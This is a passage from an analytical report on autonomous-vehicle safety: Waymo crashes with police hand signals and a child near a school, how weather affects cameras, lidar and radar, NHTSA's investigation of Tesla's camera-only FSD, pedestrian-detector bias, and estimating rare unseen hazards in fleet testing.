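The errors involving the pickup and the bus were about motion, but on 8 May 2026 a Waymo car crashed because it did not keep following an instruction. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled the car to stop. It stopped at the line. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared to clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* relays this account from Waymo's filing for recall 26E087.

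Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo sent to NHTSA, probably about the same event, although the published copy omits the day. On a morning in May, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, then drove on after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed a passenger car into the intersection from the side. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the two collided. The report gives a speed of 8 miles an hour and no injuries, though both cars had to be towed. It does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop, or that the car had lost sight of anyone, so if this is the same crash, the report leaves out its main cause.

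TecnoAndroid concludes that the car did not retain the officer's gesture once the officer was out of sight. That fits the sequence of events, but the software might instead have stored the gesture and wrongly treated it as no longer applying. Either way, a car has to keep following an instruction to stop after the signal is out of view.

Ordinary traffic lights cause less trouble than an officer directing traffic. A driverless car's map can record where each light is, so if a lorry blocks the view, the software still has a record that there is a light to obey. An officer isn't on the map, and the software has to detect the officer, recognise the signal, and then store the instruction until something cancels it.

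Deciding what should cancel an officer's instruction to stop is difficult. If the car waits until the same officer waves it on, it may be stuck when the officer walks back to a patrol car or a colleague takes over. If the instruction expires after a fixed time, the car may set off while the officer is still holding traffic back. The cross traffic hid the officer, but it could have helped the software decide. An officer usually stops one line of cars to let another through, so the vehicles crossing the intersection suggested that the instruction still applied.

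The car had already detected the officer and correctly obeyed the signal. A higher camera might have kept the officer in view over the roofs of passing cars, though not over a lorry. It would have prevented this crash only by removing the car's need to remember the officer.

Waymo took much longer to correct this problem than the companies had taken with the pickup and the bus. It began installing updates in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. TecnoAndroid reports that NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how the cars should respond to hand signals. That may help explain the delay, since a rule for obeying people is harder to specify than a rule for following a bus. Waymo told Engadget, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, only that it aimed to handle such intersections better, so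 it is unclear whether the cars now remember a signal or simply wait longer.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier example of the same pattern, in which cars stopped correctly for a school bus but moved off too soon, while its lights were still flashing (discussed in a later section).

### A child behind a queue of cars

Sometimes the car cannot detect a person until it is almost too late. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video.

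The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle's right rear door, went round its front, and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

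Waymo said the car detected her immediately and slowed from 17 to less than 6 miles an hour before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo also claimed a "significant reduction in impact speed and severity" compared with an attentive human driver in the same situation.

No human driver faced that situation, so the comparison relies on a model of how quickly a person would have reacted, and the result depends heavily on that reaction time. By a rough calculation, if the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles an hour. A driver who braked just as hard but started 0.3 seconds later would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour. One who started half a second later would barely have braked before hitting her. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible if the comparison begins when the girl came into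 view.

A careful driver might have been going more slowly before that point, however. When a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed is given by

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

The Waymo car had slowed from 17 miles an hour to 6 or less by the time it hit her, so braking reduced the square of its speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so if the car had been going 15 miles an hour at the same spot, with the same reaction time and braking, it would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed, but it doesn't require an estimate of how hard the car braked.

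The car was within the speed limit when the crash happened. It was in a 25-mile-an-hour school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone, which the car would cover in about a second and a half. A legal speed can still be too high for the conditions, and these conditions called for caution. NHTSA (2026) listed a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, during normal drop-off hours.

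Within days of the crash, NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue of cars waiting at a stop sign. Either scene suggests that someone might step out, but a queue of stopped cars outside a school also suggests that children may be getting out of them.

A planner can allow for hidden people by assuming that someone might come out from behind each obstruction and choosing a speed from which the car could still stop. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within 10 metres from about 24 miles an hour, within 5 metres from about 16, and within 3 metres from about 12. If the car followed this rule on every street with parked cars, it would crawl for most of its journey. The software therefore has to judge where a hidden person is likely, for example from the school, the time of day, the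 children on the pavement and the queue. Each of those may be on its list of objects or its map, but it has to combine them before anyone appears.

Better sensors on the car would probably not have helped much, because the Suburban blocked their view. A low sensor might have detected the girl's feet beneath the Suburban, and a camera on the school building could have seen her, though it would have helped only if it could warn the car. The car did not need either device to slow down in advance.

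NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January 2026. The NTSB is also investigating and intends to determine a probable cause and issue safety recommendations. In November, The Straits Times mentioned both investigations but reported no findings from either.

### Who is signalling, and to whom?

Recall 26E087 concerned an officer's signal that the car had interpreted correctly. In other cases, the software must first recognize that someone is giving an instruction. At a fire, a hose across the road may be the only barrier. The Drive (2023) reported that San Francisco firefighters smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it from driving over one. A car could make that mistake because it failed to detect a thin object lying flat on the road, which better sensing might fix. It could also detect the hose and correctly determine that driving over it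 would not damage the car, but fail to account for the firefighters' need for water. A person would infer that need from the fire engine beside the hose.

Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars could enter freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is social as well as rule-based. Drivers wave each other ahead at stop signs, and when the traffic lights fail, they work out an order among themselves. His example is a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold traffic back. When he first encountered one, he didn't know what it was but assumed he shouldn't overtake. A Waymo car tried to get past one in November 2026 (discussed in a later section).

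Hogan also asks what a driverless car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. If the software obeys anyone who waves, a prankster can send it into cross traffic. If it obeys only people in police uniform, it will ignore a construction worker with a stop sign or a motorist warning of a crash round the bend.

One solution is for the software to stop for almost anyone but require strong evidence of authority before it drives through a red light. Wrongly obeying a signal to stop usually causes only a delay, while wrongly obeying a signal to go can cause a collision. The car would still be easy to obstruct, though, and if it stopped for every raised hand it could block a fire engine.

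Hogan expects companies to solve these problems "recall by recall". The towed pickup and the bus partly support him, since each involved a specific wrong forecast that engineers could reproduce and correct. Hand signals are more open-ended. Engineers can teach the software to remember a raised palm, but the next officer may use a torch, shout, or park a patrol car across the lane.

The car also has to work out whom a signal is for, because a gesture that means "go" to one driver may mean "stay where you are" to another. According to the Austin crash report, several officers were directing traffic, and one of them waved in the car that the Waymo then encountered. When an officer 30 metres away points at one lane and then at the next, 3.5 metres to the side, the outstretched arm turns by less than seven degrees and the hand moves about eight centimetres. Sharper cameras and lidar would make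 that movement easier to measure, but darkness or rain could hide it.

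## How much do darkness, bad weather and the choice of sensors matter?

Darkness and bad weather reduce the information that a car's sensors collect, and the software that processes it can't fully make up the loss. Cameras, lidar and radar are affected in different ways, so there is good reason to fit all three. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and since 2024 NHTSA has been investigating whether its supervised driving system detects when visibility is too poor for them.

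### What weather does to each sensor

A camera measures the light that reaches each pixel. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects 10,000 of them on average varies by about 100 from one image to the next, or 1%. At night it might collect 100 and vary by 10, or 10%. If a coat is 10% darker than the road behind it, the difference is obvious in a pixel by day but no bigger than the random variation at night. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

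Glare gives a camera too much light. A pixel can record only so much light before it shows plain white. A low sun turns the part of the image around it white, while dust on the glass scatters sunlight across the rest and lowers the contrast. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the shaded parts of the scene go dark.

In fog, droplets scatter light on its way from an object to the camera, so distant objects fade into grey. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset for testing perception in fog, defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its clear-air contrast. If *V* is the visibility, the share of contrast left at distance *R* is

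$$C = 0.05^{R/V}$$

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back. If fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, the share of the signal that remains is *C* squared. The signal also weakens with the square of the distance, as it does in clear air. The table applies these formulas to the three fog densities in *FogDrive*. Its last column assumes a lidar that can just detect a dark object 200 metres away on a clear day.

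| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar signal left at 50 m | Lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% | 200 m |
| 165 m | 40% | 16% | 63 m |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.3% | 31 m |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The two middle columns can't be used to rank the sensors, because lidar can work with a small fraction of its usual signal, whereas an object at 5% contrast is nearly invisible in a camera image. The last column shows how much range lidar can lose. At 40 miles an hour, the car in the earlier example needed about 32 metres to stop on a dry road, so in the densest fog this lidar would detect the object slightly too late.

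Fog can also create false lidar points. Droplets close to the car reflect part of each pulse. The simulator behind *FogDrive* replaces a real object's point with a nearer one when the reflection from the droplets is stronger than the reflection from the object. Software that looks for occupied space may then detect an obstacle in empty air. Raindrops and snowflakes have a similar effect, and a wet road can reflect the pulse away from the car, leaving gaps in the lidar's data for the road surface. Darkness doesn't impair lidar, because lidar supplies its own light.

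Automotive radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Large raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength and weaken the signal more. Radar's main weakness is its coarse resolution. An antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam about 2 degrees across, which is more than 2 metres wide at a distance of 60 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may appear as part of the car unless the radar can separate them by speed. Reflections off walls and barriers can also make the radar detect an object where there is none.

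Mud or water on a sensor's cover can block the view in any weather. A drop of dirty water just in front of a small lens can hide a whole vehicle. Wipers and jets help, but the software first has to detect that the cover is dirty.

### Why tests disagree about the damage

Measured results do not always match these expectations. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested lidar detection on two datasets of snowy driving and found that accuracy consistently improved as the snow grew heavier. Falling snow added noise, but the objects returned many more laser points, which more than made up for it. The suggested explanation, which Yang and Bos have not yet confirmed, is that snow settling on vehicles enlarges them and turns a shiny surface, which reflects the laser away, into a matt one. This would help less in detecting a pedestrian who has just stepped outside and has little snow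 on them.

A label such as "snow" or "fog" also doesn't show how much of the view the camera has lost. *RAF* (2026), which proposes a way of combining sensors, therefore sorts the 58 driving sequences in the K-Radar dataset by the state of the camera image. The image was entirely clear in 21 sequences, partly obscured in 28, and completely covered by snow, rain or fog in the other nine, with no objects visible. A camera detector can't find objects in those nine, however well it is trained. The dataset deliberately includes bad weather, so nine in 58 is not an estimate of how often this happens on the road.

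How much accuracy a detector loses in bad conditions also depends on its training. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains camera detectors only on clear daytime scenes and then tests them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. This shows how well a detector copes with conditions missing from its training. The results are a poor estimate of the loss in a working robotaxi, because software trained on thousands of foggy drives should lose less accuracy.

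Simulation lets researchers control the weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that dense fog and low light, combined with objects blocking one another, significantly degraded detection in a simulator. But the way a simulation is designed can favour one sensor. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fog and rain had negligible effects on radar and moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. It therefore leaves its simulated radar data undegraded, as does *FogDrive*, because an unvalidated model of radar in fog could introduce errors. That choice is sensible, but it tends to make any system using radar look robust, so these simulations can't establish how much radar would help on a real road.

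### When combining sensors helps, and when it causes conflicts

Combining sensors works best when they fail at different times. In a hypothetical example, a car encounters 100,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them in dense fog. In clear air, its camera misses 4% of pedestrians and its lidar misses 2%. In fog, the camera misses 60% and the lidar 50%. If the sensors fail independently within each condition, both miss about 79 of the 99,000 pedestrians in clear air and 300 of the 1,000 in fog. Fog accounts for 1% of the encounters but nearly four-fifths of the pedestrians both sensors miss.

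Multiplying the camera's and lidar's average miss rates gives only about 113 misses instead of 379, because that calculation ignores how fog weakens both sensors at once. Adding a radar that missed 20% of pedestrians in any weather would cut the 379 misses to about 76. The radar is much worse than the camera or lidar in clear air, but its miss rate doesn't rise in fog. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) makes a similar case for radar, noting that methods for cleaning up lidar data often have limited success once weather has badly corrupted it.

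The example counts a pedestrian as detected if any sensor reports one, so every sensor's false alarms count too. If the software instead requires all the sensors to agree, it brakes less often for false alarms, but it misses every pedestrian that even one sensor misses.

Better systems change the weight they give each sensor according to conditions. Suppose the radar detects something stationary ahead while the camera image shows an empty road. The radar may have picked up a bridge, or there may be a stopped lorry hidden from the camera by fog. The software can tell which is more likely only if it estimates how clear the camera's view is. *RAF* estimates the reliability of each sensor before combining their data. Researchers have mostly tested how well such systems detect objects, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026) points out that the effect of conflicting sensor data on a car's later decisions remains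 largely unexplored.

### Tesla's argument for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also wrote that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He has called lidar a "fool's errand", as KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported in 2024. Nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles use radar and lidar as well as cameras.

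Tesla's case has some merit. Road signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed for eyesight, so every driverless car needs good cameras. Using fewer sensors also makes the car cheaper and leaves fewer conflicting readings to reconcile. Musk's remark about noise is weak as a general argument, because software that gives each sensor the right weight can ignore the radar whenever it adds nothing. But the remark may well have been true of Tesla's radar and the software that combined its readings with those from the cameras.

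A more basic problem with the comparison to human eyesight is that people also crash when they can't see, so matching human vision would not be enough in blinding sun. Some of Tesla's critics also overstate their case. Jalopnik writes that the conditions that impair Tesla's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar, which is fair for radar in fog but not for lidar.

A camera-only car could still be safe if its software reliably detected when the cameras had a poor view and made the car slow down or stop. The car might then have to stay parked in weather that a car with radar could handle, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. Safety therefore depends heavily on the software detecting camera failures, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla's record on this.

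### The investigation into Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes

In late November 2023, two vehicles collided in blinding sun on an Arizona freeway. A 71-year-old woman got out of another car to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes, Krisher (2024) reported in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The dead woman's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and later settled on undisclosed terms.

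NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported this crash and three others in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the investigation covered about 2.41 million vehicles. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had six more recent incidents to examine. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimated that the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026.

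The suspected defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers to the agency. In each, Full Self-Driving had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

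Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the update. It also suspects that Tesla under-reported such crashes over part of the period, because limitations in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

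All the cars in this investigation use a supervised system, in which a person is responsible for watching the road, so the crashes are better evidence about sensing and warnings than about the safety of a driverless service. A car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to warn, so its software has to slow down or stop by itself. The operator of a driverless service can also keep its cars off the road when fog is forecast. The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far these cars drove in poor visibility. But the findings matter for Tesla's driverless taxis, whose crash record is discussed in a later section, because the two systems share the part of the software that processes camera images, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

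NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests. It asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the letter doesn't describe the document's contents. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which would presumably make it easier to miss. Finally, it asks Tesla to justify public claims such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

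Several requests concern "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the problem of glare. The name probably means that the neural network receives raw pixel counts instead of an image processed for human viewing. That could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that was already full or light that dust had scattered before it reached the lens.

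Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way in October, and there has been no sign of a recall or closure since.

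Tesla executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, TTNews reported. On 21 November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of the software, which it says handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and manages speed better in bad weather. Nobody has independently tested these claims. The release notes reproduced by Teslarati also mention better monitoring of drivers in hats and sunglasses, but less strict monitoring in the faster driving profiles, which is questionable because the driver is the backup for the cameras.

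NHTSA has requested data that could help settle the dispute over sensors. The agency asked for the greatest distances at which Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers can compare those distances with the distance a Tesla needs to stop at a given speed.

NHTSA also asked for any comparisons of performance across versions of the system, and for tests in poor visibility from before and after the switch to cameras alone. These would be harder to interpret, because Tesla was also changing much else in the software. A cleaner experiment would use recordings from cars that carry all three sensors. Engineers could train one detector on the cameras alone and another on all the sensors, run both on the same drives, and count the hazards each missed when set to the same rate of false alarms. If the difference disappeared even in fog and glare,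 that would strongly support Tesla's decision to rely on cameras. Crash rates isolate the effect of the sensors less well, because the companies also differ in software, maps, cities and supervision.

### Do detectors miss some pedestrians more often?

Even with a clear view, a detector may miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors, four designed for pedestrians and four for objects in general. On average, their miss rate for pedestrians was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. That figure appears to be in percentage points, since the study compares groups by subtracting one miss rate from the other.

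Size may explain much of this gap, because both children and undetected pedestrians tended to occupy smaller boxes in the images. A child 1.1 metres tall at 30 metres looks as tall in an image as a 1.7-metre adult at 46 metres, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels has to be closer to detect the child. Comparing children with adults in boxes of the same size would show whether anything else contributes. If size is the whole cause, sharper cameras should help. If the detectors have learned too little about how children look and move, they need more children in their training data. Lidar would not remove a gap due to size, because a smaller body also returns fewer laser points.

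The results for skin tone are less clear. The average gap in miss rate between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people was 0.44%, which was not statistically significant. None of the four specialised detectors showed a significant gap, but three of the four general ones did, ranging from 2.17% to 3.9%. The average gap grew from 0.15% by day to 3.16% at night. That was not significant either, but it is what one would expect if the detectors struggle with low contrast, so we can't conclude that they work equally well for everyone after dark.

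*Bias Behind the Wheel* describes the eight detectors as state of the art but doesn't say whether any of them is used in cars on the road. Its figures are a good reason to test commercial systems for the same gaps, but they can't be used to estimate how large the gaps in those systems are. A person's skin tone may also affect detection at night less in a robotaxi with lidar than in a detector that has only camera images.

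The study compared people by age, gender and skin tone, so it doesn't show whether reflective clothing helps. Reflective strips send headlight beams straight back towards the car, and the glare can saturate a camera's pixels, leaving a few white bars instead of the body outline the detector was trained to recognise. Strong reflections can also overload a lidar receiver and distort the object's apparent shape. A road worker in a reflective jacket could therefore be easy for a human driver to notice but hard for the software to classify as a person.

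## Can a fleet learn every rare hazard?

When a driverless car handles a hazard badly, engineers can correct the software for that kind of hazard. How much safer this makes the fleet depends on how much of the remaining danger comes from kinds it has already met. Driverless cars face a long tail of hazards, so many that they turn up regularly even though each one is rare. If new kinds keep appearing as the fleet drives more miles, fixing the known ones removes only part of the risk.

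### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. A company tests its cars for a billion miles in each world and fixes whatever it finds. In the first world, it sees every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second, it sees only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

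Both results follow from one formula. If kind *i* occurs at a rate of λᵢ per mile, the chance that it hasn't appeared after *t* miles is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. If engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time they see it, the rate of surprises that remains is

$$R(t) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The table shows the average distance between surprises, which is 1 divided by *R*. The last column is for a mixed world, where half the risk comes from 50 of the more common kinds of hazard and half from 50,000 of the rarer kinds.

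| Miles of testing | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.0 million |
| 10 billion | Practically no surprises | 1.1 million | 2.2 million |

In the mixed world, the distance between surprises doubles over the first billion miles and then barely increases over the next nine billion. A company in that world would see good early progress and could easily expect it to continue. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach a billion driverless miles in early 2030.

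Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the problem and did not measure them. His slide on the real world has a question mark in its heading, "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The formula assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of hazard, which is too pessimistic, because software that has learned to brake for a mattress will probably brake for a sofa too. It also assumes that every fix works, which is too optimistic.

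In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives a reason to expect a very long tail, which is that a hazard may be a combination of ordinary things that the car wasn't trained on. If someone rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the car also has to work out how they fit together. A hundred ordinary features can form 161,700 combinations of three. Most of those call for no special response, so the figure doesn't tell us how many hazards there are, but it does show how a modest list of objects could produce Koopman's second world.

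He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and concludes that every mistake not caused by an equipment fault is one. This makes the link between edge cases and mistakes true by definition, so it can't be evidence that the mistakes come from rare events. Tech Brew (2026) points out that many robotaxi mishaps involve fairly common situations, such as school buses. A fleet of thousands of cars must pass roadworks and school buses every day. Mistakes around them are poor evidence for a long tail of rare hazards, and learning from experience ought to correct them first.

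Koopman accepts that a company doesn't have to catch every edge case, only enough of them that people will tolerate the rest. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) had already argued that a car also needs to detect when it meets a surprise, so that it can stay safe without having learned that particular one. He now expects people to help remotely with the cases cars can't handle, an inference that a later section examines.

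### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can't count the hazards it has never met, but it can estimate how often the next one will be new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a log contains *n* events, and *f*₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

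This is because an event whose kind appears only once in the log would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen all the others. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* events, so the probability that the next event is of a new kind should be about *f*₁/*n*.

In a hypothetical example, a company has logged 200 events, and 60 of them are of a kind logged only once. The chance that the next event is of a kind not yet logged is about 60/200, or 30%. The table shows three hypothetical fleets that start from this point and keep logging events without fixing anything. Each cell gives the number of kinds logged only once and the estimated chance that the next event is of a new kind.

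| Events logged | 166 equally common kinds | Long tail | Very long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60, or 30% | 60, or 30% | 60, or 30% |
| 800 | 6, or 0.8% | 120, or 15% | 209, or 26% |
| 3,200 | 0, or 0% | 240, or 7.5% | 728, or 23% |

After 200 events, the three fleets look identical. By 800, the first has encountered nearly every kind of hazard, while the third is still finding new kinds almost as often as before. A single estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many rare kinds of hazard exist, and much less useful than the trend in estimates as events accumulate.

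Once engineers start fixing failures, they also have to count miles. Suppose the 200 events came from 20 million miles, and the company then fixes every known kind perfectly. Over the next 20 million miles, it should log about 60 events, all of kinds missing from the first log. The share of events that are new would rise from 30% to 100%, even though the rate of events would fall from 10 to 3 per million miles.

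A company that checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks good will also tend to stop when chance has made it look better than it should. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The researchers tried it on synthetic data and on records of AI coding agents, so its performance on driving logs is unknown. They also assume that events are independent and that the mix of hazards doesn't change.

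Driving logs can easily violate the first assumption. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes a December power cut in San Francisco that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. If 300 of those stalls were added to the 200 events in the example, the estimate would drop from 30% to 12%, although the company would have learned about only one more kind of hazard.

The answer also depends on how finely hazards are divided into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. They first sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then split these by sensor tilt and movement intensity until they had 78 kinds. The share of activity belonging to kinds with too few examples rose with each split, even though the recordings stayed the same. With still finer divisions, about 95%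 of the activity belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues sorted three-second scenes of German highway traffic into categories. They then calculated how many scenes they would need to be 95% sure of having seen every category, plus a hypothetical new one that appears in one scene in 1,000. They would need 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. Their 9,841 training scenes would therefore meet that standard with 64 categories but fall far short with 128.

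For a hypothetical category that makes up one scene in 100,000, they needed about 300,000 scenes whichever list they used. That agrees with the rule that it takes about 3/*p* tries to be 95% sure of seeing something with frequency *p* at least once. Their scenes recorded only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a ladder in the road would not have registered as a new kind of scene.

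All this makes it hard for outsiders to apply the method to a robotaxi company. Seven Waymo recalls between 2024 and 2026 concerned a towed vehicle, poles, school buses, flooded roads, hand signals and, twice, closed freeway lanes. Five of the seven are of a kind seen only once, so the method would give 71%, but that figure means very little because one recall can cover a dozen events of the same kind, and minor events don't lead to recalls. A useful estimate would need the company's full log, with events sorted into kinds by a rule the company had fixed in advance.

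### How a fleet learns from one event

A fleet's ability to learn from hazards is weakest when the software misses one completely and no harm results. If a robotaxi swerves late around a ladder in its lane, software on the car flags the moment for engineers, perhaps because of the sharp steering, a disagreement between camera and lidar, or an intervention by a safety driver. If the car drives over the ladder without reacting, the jolt might be the only thing that could trigger a flag.

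Engineers then search the fleet's stored drives for similar scenes. Often, a neural network converts each scene into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers, and engineers retrieve the closest matches. This might turn up 40 more ladders, including some that caused no trouble. People label them and check whether the software missed the ladder, misjudged it or planned badly around it, because each error needs a different correction.

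Forty ladders are too few to train on, so engineers often simulate more. They can place a ladder in recorded scenes at other angles and distances, or at night. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, describes a commercial version of this process in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). The company uses two tools, Meteor and Genario, to identify rare failures and create targeted training for them.

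Simulation can also estimate how often a rare event leads to a crash. If a crash happens once in a million simulated drives, engineers need about 100 million drives to see 100 crashes, which would pin the rate down to within roughly 10%. Importance sampling reduces that number. Engineers draw the drives from a harsher distribution *q* instead of the realistic one *p*, and then scale each crash down by how much likelier they made it, so that a crash made ten times likelier counts as a tenth of one:

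$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If the harsher drives made every crash exactly 1,000 times more likely, 100,000 of them would produce as many crashes, on average, as 100 million ordinary drives. Real gains are smaller. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, ran a complete driving system on a simulated highway and needed between a half and a twentieth of the usual computing effort. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, has built a tool named BreakPoint that searches for situations likely to cause a collision.

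These methods work on hazards that somebody has already put into the simulator. The formula requires *p*, the real frequency of each situation, which engineers can't supply for an object nobody thought of. Koopman makes the same criticism of simulation and closed test tracks in his 2018 slides.

Next, the engineers retrain the network. Adding a few hundred examples of ladders to millions of others may hardly change it, but giving the ladders much more weight may make it mistake road markings for ladders or get worse at something else. Koopman speculates that end-to-end systems are particularly difficult to correct this way, because it can be hard to find training data that will remove one specific error.

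Regression tests are meant to catch such side effects by requiring new software to pass a library of old scenes before it can go any further. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn of what software testers call the pesticide paradox, in which debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs those tests can find. The program may still fail in a slightly different scene. An update can even introduce a new fault, as one did with Waymo's cars and school buses (discussed in a later section).

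Finally, the company releases the software in stages. The new version might first run silently on cars that another version is driving, then drive a small part of the fleet, and then all of it. Staging catches gross errors well. But a tenth of Waymo's fleet covers only about 385,000 miles in a week, and by the same rule of three, a week without a given failure gives 95% confidence only that it happens less than once every 128,000 miles. If a fleet encounters a ladder once in several million miles, the first real test of the fix will probably come after the full release.

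### Recognising that a scene is unfamiliar

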